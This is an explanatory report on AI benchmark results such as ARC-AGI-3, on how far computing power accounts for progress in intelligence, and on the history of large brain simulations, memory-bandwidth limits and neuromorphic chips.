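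The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the test conditions matter. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised older material when it became too long. Chollet accepted such settings if they are available to every user and were not developed for the test. He ruled out software that contains knowledge of the test's format.

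He has a good reason for this rule. With software hand-made for one familiar game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one. Lanier complained about this kind of brittleness.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent under ARC Prize's standard conditions, at a cost of $26,000. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved a perfect score in December, but with a special setup, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Under the scoring formula, a perfect score means that the model used no more actions than the human baseline on any level.

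It is harder to say whether developers achieved this performance in the way Chollet warned about. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, and so could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Practice on similar puzzles may therefore explain part of its high score.

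The scoring also doesn't count the computing an AI does between actions. A model can consider thousands of possibilities, make one good move and get full marks. So ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an AI uses its experience of the game rather than its computing power. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows cost next to performance because the organisation considers efficiency part of intelligence.

This weakens Chollet's distinction between intelligence and performance gained through more computing. If a model can learn a new game in fewer moves by thinking longer between them, more computing has produced some of the efficiency that he wanted to measure. The distinction is still useful, because language models learn from vastly more text than any person reads. But while his test seemed to show in March that AI could hardly learn anything new without help, that was no longer a reasonable conclusion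 by September.

### Whether computing is necessary, sufficient or helpful

AI has also advanced on problems that matter outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines, open since the 1970s. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a central problem about waves. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

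The Remote Labor Index covers more ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. It doesn't cover physical work, where AI remains much weaker. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The price-performance of AI chips probably improved by only about half in those thirteen months, so most of the rise must have come from higher spending and better methods rather than cheaper hardware.

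Someone who says that computing power brings intelligence may mean that AI needs a lot of it, that it is enough on its own, or that it makes the right methods easier to find.

Today's AI clearly needs a lot of computing power. At a million operations per second, roughly the speed of the machines AI researchers used until 1990, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about three trillion years. Even with methods a million times as efficient, it would take about three million years. But better methods keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires, as they did in chess, so these figures don't establish a minimum.

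Computing power alone is not enough for intelligence, as OpenAI found when its larger GPT-4.5 scored below its reasoning models. Kurzweil told both Searle and Lanier that computing power was necessary but not sufficient, so refuting the claim that it is sufficient does not refute him.

The evidence best fits the idea that more computing power makes good methods easier to find. Researchers could see what convolutional networks, transformers and training on text could do only once they had enough computing power to try them at scale. It is hard to say how much of the progress is due to computing power, because the number of researchers and the funding grew at the same time.

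Some advances also need surprisingly little hardware to run. In the 2026 ARC Prize competition, the winning score on the previous version of Chollet's test rose to 91.25 per cent, from 24.03 per cent a year earlier. According to Faisal, all the winning programs can solve the puzzles offline, without a connection to a leading company's data centre. The teams may still have built on models that were expensive to train.

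## How large a brain simulation can today's computers run?

The largest supercomputers can run models with as many neurons as a human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) describes the latest example, a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese machine LineShine. But the model's neurons are very simple, its synapses never change, and its wiring is random within limits set by brain scans. Nobody has reported a model of this size that runs as fast as a brain or behaves like one.

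Researchers express the speed of a simulation as a slowdown factor, which is computing time divided by the biological time simulated. If a computer takes 40 minutes to simulate one second, the factor is 2,400. A factor of 1 means the simulation runs in real time.

The table shows how the record developed. Many of the older figures come from a survey in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). A blank means that the researchers didn't give a figure or that it can't be calculated from the published ones.

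| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Slowdown factor | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | Simple spiking | 27 processors | 4,320,000 | Anatomy of cat visual cortex |
| IBM, half a mouse cortex, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | Point | Blue Gene/L | 10 | Random |
| IBM, mouse scale, 2007 | 16 million | 128 billion | Point | Blue Gene/L | 34 | Random |
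| IBM, rat scale, 2007 | 58 million | 461 billion | Point | Blue Gene/L | 65 | Random |
| IBM, cat scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Point | Blue Gene/P | 643 for each spike per second | Cat anatomy |
| IBM Compass, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Point, on–off synapses | Blue Gene/Q | 388 | Map of macaque brain regions |
| IBM Compass, late 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Point, on–off synapses | Sequoia | 1,542 | Map of macaque brain regions |
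| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point | K | 2,400 | Random |
| Layered cortex, 2019 | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | Point | K | 322 | Distance between neurons |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2020 | 68 billion | | Point | K | 578 | Known anatomy |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 | Human brain scans |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Multi-compartment | Fugaku | 32 | Mouse cell and wiring databases |
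| JUPITER scaling work, 2025 | about 20 billion | about 100 trillion | Point | JUPITER | | |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | LineShine | | Human brain scans |

### Izhikevich's one second

The first model of human size ran on a very small computer. Eugene Izhikevich, a mathematician at The Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, finished the simulation on 27 October 2005. His own account, which Kulchenko copied in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, describes a sheet of cortex measuring 300 by 300 millimetres together with parts of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. A cluster of 27 processors needed 50 days to simulate one second:

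50 days × 86,400 seconds per day = 4,320,000 seconds

The model produced some of the rhythms that electrodes pick up from real brains. Its synapses couldn't learn, and a second is too short to show much else. The institute, quoted by Gruber (2013), described the run as a useful benchmark for the resources that models of this size need.

In a lecture reported in TCU 360's *Researcher imitates real brain activity*, Izhikevich said that just under a million processors might be able to run such a model in real time by 2016. At 2005 speeds, and if the work could be divided perfectly, running it in real time would take 27 × 4,320,000 processors, or about 117 million. For one million to be enough, each would have to be 117 times as fast, which requires 6.9 doublings in eleven years, or one about every 19 months.

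Single processors had improved at nearly that rate for two decades, but heat was just then slowing their improvement. The number of processors grew faster than Izhikevich needed. IBM's Sequoia had almost 1.6 million processor cores in 2012, four years before his date, but it ran a much cruder model 1,542 times slower than real time.

### From half a mouse to 530 billion neurons

Sequoia's run was the last in a series led by Dharmendra Modha, a computer scientist at IBM. The series began in February 2007 at the scale of half a mouse cortex, as Modha (2007) announced in *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations*. By November his team had reached the scale of a rat, which Modha described as "near real-time" in the title of *Supercomputing 2007*.

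The speeds described as "near" real time varied widely, partly because speed depends on how active the model is. The computer must update every synapse that a spike reaches, so a network that fires more often takes longer to simulate. The half-mouse model took 10 seconds for each simulated second when its neurons fired once per second on average. The rat-scale model took 65 seconds at 7.2 spikes per second.

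IBM reported that its 2009 cat-scale model ran 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second in the neurons' average firing rate. At the average of 19.1 spikes per second listed by Lu and colleagues, the model would run about 12,300 times slower than real time. The Berkeley Lab's announcement, *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009), called this model near real-time.

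IBM then changed its goal to simulating a planned chip called TrueNorth, whose circuits imitate neurons. *Compass*, by Preissl, Wong and colleagues, describes the simulation program of the same name. The chip's synapses were single bits, either on or off, and each neuron had only 256 of them, whereas the team assumed about 10,000 for a neuron in the brain. A map of the macaque brain determined which groups of neurons were connected over long distances.

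Because each synapse needed so little storage, the simulations could be very large. In *10^14*, Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) simulated 530 billion neurons, about six times as many as a human brain has. They simulated half a second at a time, which takes about 13 minutes at their slowdown. DARPA, the American military research agency funding the work, had set the target of 10¹⁴ synapses. The team stated clearly that this was not a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

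### The quarrel over the cat brain

Modha's team won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing, for the cat-scale run in November 2009. A few days later, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, wrote to IBM's chief technical officer to complain. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* reports that he also called it a hoax and said the model was "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity".

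IBM's claim was correct if judged only by the number of neurons and synapses. A table in Ananthanarayanan (2009), the paper that won the prize, lists 763 million neurons and 6.1 trillion synapses for a cat's cortex. The model had twice as many neurons and almost 50% more synapses. Markram objected to what IBM counted as a neuron. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes his complaint that IBM had used point neurons, with no branches, no detailed ion channels and trivial synapses.

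Simulating a neuron in detail can take far more computing than simulating a simple one. Carlsmith allowed between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, depending on how much detail matters. Ignoring the synapses, a computer that could run 1.6 billion neurons at the bottom of that range could run only 160,000 at the top. Markram's team could therefore do a great deal of computing and still report a small number of neurons.

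Modha had said before the announcement that the model was functionally less powerful than a cat's brain, and according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he kept telling journalists that it was "cat-scale" and not a cat brain. The article defends the prize as a computing award. The team had spread the work over 147,000 processors so evenly that their loads differed by only 0.3 per cent. Few people who read the headlines would have understood the distinction between "cat-scale" and a cat brain, though, so Markram's complaint about the publicity was reasonable.

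But nobody had shown that Markram's more detailed neurons worked any better. The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski pointed out in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* that neither model could sense or move anything. The activity in both looked more like sleep or epilepsy than the behaviour of a cat. He suggested that Markram and Modha compare their models directly to find out how much brain function is lost when neurons are simplified.

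The journalist John Horgan was harsher in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, comparing both simulations to the plastic brains that neuroscientists keep on their desks. He noted that Markram himself had said people could build a human brain within ten years. Horgan's main point was that neuroscientists didn't know what to include in a simulation or leave out.

That problem is difficult because real neurons vary so much. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung explains that each neuron is in principle unique because each has its own arrangement of ion channels. Some of this variety may be essential and some may make no difference. Comparing simulations by neuron count is informative only when their models treat neurons in roughly the same way, and Modha's and Markram's did not.

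### The K computer and the cerebellum

In 2013 a Japanese and German team simulated 1.73 billion neurons on 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer. Gizmodo reported that simulating one second of activity took about 40 minutes, and that the team had connected the neurons at random. The team wanted to test the limits of the computer and of NEST, their simulation software, according to Medical Design Briefs' *Supercomputer used to create giant neuronal network simulation*.

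Six years later, other researchers used the same computer to run a model with over three times as many neurons, only 322 times slower than real time. They simulated about 18 times as many synapses per second of computing. Since the hardware hadn't changed, the gain must have come from different software and a different network, in which the chance of a connection between two neurons depended on the distance between them.

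The K computer also ran the first human-scale simulation of a cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons. It ran 578 times slower than real time according to the paper's abstract, as reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, or 416 times slower according to Lu and colleagues. The cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons, but most of them are tiny cells with few connections. If the average is 85 synapses per neuron, as Lu and colleagues state, the model had about 5.8 trillion synapses, just over half as many as the random network of 2013.

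Some smaller models already run in real time. In 2019, researchers simulated a cerebellum with a billion neurons, about the size of a cat's, and each second of biological activity took 0.78 seconds to simulate.

### Models with 86 billion neurons

Lu's group at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain using 14,012 GPUs. The model had 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired an average of 7 times per second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times per second. Real neurons mostly fire fewer than 7 times per second.

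The researchers also tried to make the model match a particular person's brain activity. Functional MRI measures blood oxygen, which changes with the activity of nearby neurons. Lu and colleagues first adjusted the synapse strengths in a smaller network of 200 million neurons until its predicted blood signals followed the scans. They then drew the full model's synapse strengths from the same distributions. During a task in which the person judged pictures, the correlation between model and brain was above 0.65. This is more than earlier giant simulations had attempted. But the researchers used the scans to fit the model, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of new scans would be.

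In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024), a commentary on the published version, two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories called the work an important milestone, though its neurons were simplified and all alike. They estimated that it included a tenth of the brain's synapses and used a tenth of the speed of an exascale machine, one that does 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Today's largest computers should therefore be roughly powerful enough to model every synapse. (The fraction of a tenth assumes a quadrillion synapses. If the brain has only 100 trillion, the model included almost half.)

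Wang and Aimone want simulations to run much faster than real time, because many brain disorders develop over weeks or months. A simulation running 65 times slower than real time would need more than five years to simulate one month.

Late in 2025, Markus Diesmann's group at the Jülich research centre in Germany reported that its software could scale to about 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cerebral cortex, on JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer. The result concerned how large a network the machine can handle, and the group had not built a working cortex.

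### What CerebroSim contains

CerebroSim has twice as many synapses as the Fudan model. Feng and colleagues constructed it from MRI scans in the following steps:

1. They divided the brain into voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan. There are 18,432 in the cortex and 1,536 in the rest of the brain.
2. They gave each voxel a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies. The cortex received about 16 billion neurons and the rest 70 billion.
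3. They estimated the connections between voxels from diffusion scans, which follow the movement of water along bundles of nerve fibres. If 3 per cent of the connection strength leaving one voxel leads to another, 3 per cent of its outgoing connections are expected to go there.
4. Inside each voxel, they arranged leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in a standard small circuit and added random background input.
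5. They drew the strength and delay of every synapse at random from a bell curve.

A cortical voxel in this model contains nearly 900,000 neurons, and a voxel elsewhere contains about 46 million. The scans constrain how strongly voxels are connected, but not which neurons connect to which. None of the model's 100 trillion synapses corresponds to an observed synapse. Another set of random numbers would produce a different brain that fits the scans equally well.

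The synapses are also fixed, so the model can't learn. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its rules for a whole brain. Fixed synapses also make the model much easier to run, since the program can recalculate each one when needed instead of storing it.

Feng and colleagues compared a normal version of their model with an epileptic one, in which the neurons fired in more irregular clusters. They showed the spikes of 5,638 neurons from one area of the cortex, or about one neuron in 15 million. These spikes are a useful check that the network behaves sensibly, but we can learn little from them about the rest of the model. They acknowledge that the output of such simulations doesn't yet match functional MRI signals well.

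The main part of the run took roughly 2,900 seconds. Feng and colleagues don't state how many seconds of brain activity they simulated, so the slowdown relative to real time is unknown. It would be about 2,900 times if they simulated one second and about 48 times if they simulated a minute.

### A mouse cortex in more detail

Other researchers used their computing power to simulate the brain in more detail. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of a whole mouse cortex, with 86 connected regions, that ran on Fugaku in 2025. The model represents each neuron as a tree of compartments (Liarokapis, 2025, *Simulation of How Brain Works*), so it can include the flow of signals along dendrites. The wiring and cell types came from the institute's databases of real mouse brains, according to GeekWire.

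Simulating one second of activity on Fugaku took up to 32 seconds. In 2007, IBM had reported almost the same slowdown, a factor of 34, for a mouse-scale network with nearly twice as many neurons and five times as many synapses. Fugaku is almost a thousand times as fast as the fastest supercomputer of 2007, but the progress over those eighteen years is in the detail of the simulated neurons rather than their number or the speed of the simulation. The neurons in IBM's model had no internal structure.

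Today's computers still can't simulate a human brain in this kind of detail. Fugaku's model has about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person. Running 86 billion such neurons at the same slowdown would take a computer nearly 10,000 times as powerful, even if the number of synapses per neuron stayed the same.

### Size and speed compared with the forecasts

The growth of computers predicted the size of brain simulations fairly well, but researchers can reach almost any size if they are free to choose the speed and level of detail. Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons on 27 processors by taking 50 days to simulate one second. In 2012, IBM exceeded the number of neurons in a human brain by making the synapses very simple.

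A better measure combines size and speed. Dividing the number of synapses by the slowdown gives a rough idea of how many synapses the same program and computer could simulate in real time:

| Run | Synapses ÷ slowdown |
|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 230 million |
| IBM, rat scale, 2007 | 7.1 billion |
| K computer, 2013 | 4.3 billion |
| IBM Compass, late 2012 | 89 billion |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | 735 billion |
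| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 0.8 billion |

The figure rose about a hundredfold from the rat-scale model to the Fudan model, both of which used point neurons firing at about 7 spikes per second. It doubled about every 2.3 years, close to the pace of Moore's law in the strict sense. The combined speed of the TOP500 supercomputers rose about a thousandfold over the same period, so simulations got only part of the benefit. The comparison is rough because the models' synapses and the machines' costs differ.

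Forecasts of speed were much less accurate. At the Fudan model's rate, a network with Izhikevich's quadrillion synapses would have run about 1,400 times slower than real time in 2023, seven years after his date. Modha extrapolated the growth of supercomputers and expected one to simulate the human cortex by 2019, which he called "inevitable" in an interview quoted by Gizmodo. Vu reported that simulating it in real time would require more than an exaflop, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The first publicly ranked machine of that speed arrived in 2022, three years after Modha's date, a fairly small error for a ten-year forecast. But although several exascale machines now exist, no run in the table comes close to simulating a human cortex in real time.

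If the hundredfold improvement continued at the same pace, a model with 100 trillion simple synapses would run in real time in about 2040, and one with a quadrillion in the late 2040s. CerebroSim may already have brought those dates forward, depending on how much slower than real time it runs.

### Spaun and the question of function

A much smaller model, Spaun, came closer to doing what brains do. Chris Eliasmith and his colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada presented it in 2012. It had about 2.5 million point neurons, while IBM's largest network of the same year had roughly 200,000 times as many.

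Spaun received pictures of digits and symbols through a simulated eye and wrote its answers with a simulated arm. It could perform eight tasks, including recognising handwritten digits, remembering a list, counting and completing patterns like those in intelligence tests. Like people, it recalled the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle. Each simulated second took hours of computing.

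Eliasmith's team began with a theory of what each part of the brain calculates. They then worked out mathematically how strong the connections must be for a group of neurons to perform that calculation. Spaun's abilities therefore came from this theory rather than from copying a brain's wiring. It could switch between its eight tasks but couldn't learn an entirely new kind. Its success doesn't establish that real brains work the same way, but it does show that point neurons are enough for some interesting behaviour, which counts against Markram's suggestion that a model without dendrites and ion channels is worthless.

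Preissl and colleagues list programs for IBM's TrueNorth that recognised characters and steered robots, using networks that engineers had built for those tasks. IBM's engineers used the giant networks wired like a macaque's brain to measure how well the software scaled. The philosopher Colombo (2016) argues that some large simulations mainly show scientists how well their computers perform.

Hardware growth was a poor guide to what brain simulations could do. In early 2007, IBM could already simulate three times as many neurons as Spaun, and much faster. To build Spaun, Eliasmith's team needed five more years and a theory of what to do with the neurons.

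## Why do faster processors not speed up brain simulation equally?

A brain simulation spends most of its time moving data, and computers have improved much less at that than at arithmetic. Each spike requires very little calculation, but the program has to send it to other processors and then look up thousands of synapses scattered across their memory. CerebroSim, the human-scale simulation of 2026, used only about 1 per cent of its computer's peak speed. Neuromorphic chips, which keep memory next to the circuits that calculate, avoid some of these delays, but they haven't replaced GPUs in AI or neuroscience.

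### The path of a single spike

Researchers often time their simulators on a model circuit that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 point neurons and 300 million synapses, or 3,880 per neuron. Most programs advance it in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, describe what happens in each cycle:

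1. Each processor updates the voltages of its own neurons and notes which ones have fired.
2. It packs the identity numbers of those neurons into a buffer.
3. The processors exchange their buffers.
4. Each processor looks up the synapses that connect the firing neurons to its own. For every synapse, it fetches the target, strength and delay, then adds the strength to the input the target will receive when the delay is over.

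The last phase needs only about one addition per synapse. But the targets are scattered across memory, and nobody can predict which neurons will fire next, so the processor keeps waiting for data. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) found that memory access during this phase is practically random. The phase took more than half of simulation time with up to 512 processes. Beyond that, communication took up a larger share.

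On the LineShine supercomputer, which ran CerebroSim, memory speed limits the simulation more than arithmetic speed does. Each node (one of the separate computers that make up the machine) can do about 120 trillion operations per second and read about 8 trillion bytes per second from its fastest memory, which is 15 operations per byte. If a synapse takes up 8 bytes, a node could do 120 operations in the time it takes to read one synapse, but it needs to do only one addition. A processor with twice the arithmetic speed would still have to wait just as long for the data.

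Slow memory limits AI training less than brain simulation because training can use each parameter it fetches for many examples, while a simulation of a single brain fetches each synapse for that brain alone. Language models have a similar problem when they write for one user at a time. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 with BERT, which processes a whole text at once. The two needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 was much slower because it had to read its parameters from memory again for every token.

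### The memory wall

William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995 for the growing gap between how fast processors calculate and how fast memory can supply them. According to Gholami and colleagues, the gap kept growing for the next few decades. Compounding their two-year growth rates over ten years gives:

| Hardware | Growth every two years | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
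| Peak arithmetic | 3.0 times | 3.0⁵ ≈ 243 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5 times |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4 times | 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4 times |

Processor speed grows faster than bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second. After ten years, a processor can do 23 times as many operations for each byte it gets from memory, and 45 times as many for each byte it gets from another processor through the interconnect.

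Suppose a simulation takes 100 hours, of which 10 go to arithmetic, 50 to memory and 40 to communication. With hardware that is ten years newer, it would take

10 ÷ 243 + 50 ÷ 10.5 + 40 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 12 hours

Peak arithmetic speed has increased 243-fold, but the simulation runs only about eight times as fast. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would save only a few more minutes.

Even a small message takes time to arrive, which also limits the speed of a simulation. Neuroscientists would like to run the standard circuit 100 times faster than real time to study learning over hours or days. The computer would then have one microsecond for each 0.1-millisecond step. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructive community race* that a message takes about half a microsecond even on a modern supercomputer network, and five microseconds on an older one. A GPU needs at least 2.5 microseconds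 to start each piece of work. One leading simulator starts four per step, so this delay alone limits it to about ten times real-time speed.

Adding processors can even make a simulation slower. Schöfmann and colleagues ran the circuit 22.7 times faster than real time on four chips, but at most 15.6 times faster on eight.

Hardware designers don't expect the memory wall to go away soon. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) calls it a "perennial challenge" and says that communication becomes the main source of delay when a model runs across many chips. Zanichelli and colleagues also think that memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does.

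### How CerebroSim moves and stores its data

CerebroSim sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 18,432 nodes:

18,432 nodes × 1.206 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 2.22 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

24.44 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 2.22 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.1 per cent of peak

LineShine is about as slow on the second TOP500 test, which also spends much of its time waiting for memory, so the slowness doesn't mean the program is badly written.

In Feng and colleagues' model, a process typically sends spikes to about 19,000 others, in messages that average only 357 bytes. Network links usually need packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to reach full speed, so messages of this size would use about 4.4 per cent of a link's capacity.

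CerebroSim therefore bundles messages that are going in the same direction. Intermediate processors unpack each bundle, keep the spikes meant for them and repack the rest. Spikes also take time to travel along axons, an average of 76 time steps in the model, so the program sends urgent spikes first and the others while the processors are calculating. This made the whole simulation 59 to 262 per cent faster than with standard methods, in which every process receives all the spikes and discards those it doesn't need.

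Nodes can calculate while they wait for data from each other, but this prevents delays only if they have enough calculation to fill the wait. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain on all 18,432 nodes, each node had too little work, and efficiency fell to 71 per cent.

To save memory, CerebroSim can recreate synapses instead of storing them. When a neuron fires, the program uses the neuron's identity and other fixed information to calculate a starting number, or seed, for a random number generator. The generator then produces the targets, strengths and delays of the neuron's synapses, which are the same every time because the seed is the same. The extra calculation is worthwhile because much of the computer's arithmetic capacity would otherwise be idle. In a test on a small part of the model, a more compact index cut memory use to 65 per cent of the original, and recreating the synapses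 cut it to 21.8 per cent.

But the method works only because the wiring is random and never changes. A short seed cannot reproduce trillions of connections measured in a real brain. If the model could learn, the program would have to store every synapse that had changed, because the seed would produce only its original strength. Going from 21.8 back to 65 per cent would triple the memory needed, and a learning rule usually has to store extra information about each synapse.

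Senk and colleagues report that replacing all the varied synapse strengths in the standard test circuit with averages leaves the usual measures of its activity unchanged. A simulator can therefore pass the test without storing individual synapses, so its speed on the test may be a poor guide to how fast it could simulate a brain that learns.

### Computing only when a spike arrives

Event-driven simulation, which updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, avoids an enormous amount of work. In ten seconds of simulated time, the neurons in the standard circuit fire about 2.47 million spikes, which cause 9.6 billion synaptic events. Updating every synapse at every step would take far more:

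300 million synapses × 100,000 steps = 30 trillion updates

Event-driven simulation reduces this about 3,000-fold. The neurons still need updating at every step because their voltages change between spikes, but this adds only 7.7 billion updates (77,000 neurons × 100,000 steps).

The number of updates an event-driven program saves depends on how often neurons fire. The saving is about 3,000-fold here because there are 10,000 steps in a second and the average neuron fires only 3.2 times. At 40 spikes per second, it would be 250-fold. Each update also takes longer because event-driven programs lose the orderly memory access that makes conventional chips fast.

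### Neuromorphic chips

Engineers designed neuromorphic chips to make this kind of computing efficient. The chips have many small cores, each with its own memory for neurons and synapses. Spikes travel between cores as tiny packets, and on most of these chips a synapse does nothing until a spike arrives.

The designs differ in how much they restrict the model. IBM's TrueNorth fitted a million neurons on one chip by limiting each to 256 inputs. SpiNNaker, developed at the University of Manchester, uses ordinary low-power processor cores with a special network for spikes, so researchers can program almost any neuron model. According to heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud*, the Manchester machine has over one million cores. Intel's Loihi has specialised circuits for neurons, and its successor, Loihi 2, lets researchers write small programs for them.

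SpiNNaker's first test on the standard circuit was disappointing. SpiNNaker was designed to run in real time with one-millisecond steps, but the circuit needs 0.1-millisecond steps. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* (van Albada, Rowley and colleagues, 2018) reports that with these shorter steps, it had to run 20 times slower than real time and used about as much energy per synaptic event as a conventional cluster. A year later, another team reached real time on the same kind of chip by dividing the work differently.

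Senk and colleagues collected the results up to 2023, and Schöfmann and colleagues added their own in 2026. A slowdown factor below 1 means faster than real time:

| Year | Hardware | Slowdown factor | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Conventional cluster | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, better software | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2022 | Two conventional nodes | 0.53 | 0.48 |
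| 2023 | One RTX 4090 graphics card | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore IPUs | 0.044 | 0.013 |

(An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The energy figure for the IPUs covers only the chips, while some of the others include the whole system.)

A single gaming card was almost four times as fast as SpiNNaker and used an eighth of the energy. The comparison is partly unfair, because SpiNNaker's chips were made with a process about twenty years older. Senk and colleagues argue that its design did remarkably well for its age, and that similar designs on modern processes could plausibly run the circuit 100 times faster than real time, though this extrapolates from very few machines.

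The fastest hardware in the table is the IPU, which Graphcore built for AI and which isn't a neuromorphic chip. But each of its cores has a large local memory, the feature of neuromorphic chips that seems to matter most here. Schöfmann and colleagues could also change the neuron model in seconds by recompiling their program, whereas changing the FPGA system may mean redesigning its circuits.

All of these machines are still far less efficient than a brain, which uses between 19 and 760 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per synaptic event, according to Senk and colleagues. The IPUs use at least 17,000 times as much. At the IPUs' efficiency, a model with 100 trillion synapses, each active once per second, would need about 1.3 megawatts, compared with 20 watts for the brain. The real figure would probably be higher, because spikes would have to travel between far more chips.

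### A fly's brain on Loihi 2

Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) gave neuromorphic hardware a harder test in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*. They simulated the measured connectome of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They merged synapses that joined the same two neurons, which left about 15 million connections.

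One of the fly's neurons receives input from 10,356 others, but a Loihi 2 core has only 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses. The team's first method needed 20 chips and a limit of 4,096 inputs per neuron. They then noticed that many connections to a given neuron have the same strength and could share one entry in memory. After they rounded the strengths and capped the few extreme ones, no neuron needed more than 165 entries, and all the connections fitted on 12 chips. Like CerebroSim's method, this works only if the synapses never change, because synapses that learned separately would soon need separate entries.

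When Wang and colleagues stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, only a few hundred neurons became active. Loihi 2 simulated one second of this activity in 54 milliseconds, 82 times faster than Brian 2, a widely used simulator for conventional computers. When every neuron fired 40 times per second, Loihi 2 took 5.8 seconds and was only 2.4 times faster than Brian 2. They also report a speed-up of about 350 times, but for this they made Loihi 2's time steps ten times as long. They didn't compare Loihi 2 with a simulator designed for GPUs, which would probably have been faster than Brian 2.

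### The largest neuromorphic machines

| Machine | Chips | Neurons | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point, 2024 | 1,152 Loihi 2 | 1.15 billion | at most 2,600 watts |
| SpiNNcloud, Dresden, 2025 | 35,000 SpiNNaker2 | up to 5 billion in real time (planned) | |
| Darwin Monkey, 2025 | 960 Darwin-III | over 2 billion | about 2,000 watts |

Intel says Hala Point can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain. But it has room for only 128 billion synapses, or about 111 per neuron, whereas the standard cortical circuit has 3,880 per neuron. Holding CerebroSim's 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, which together could draw up to two megawatts. Intel also says the machine isn't meant for modelling brains.

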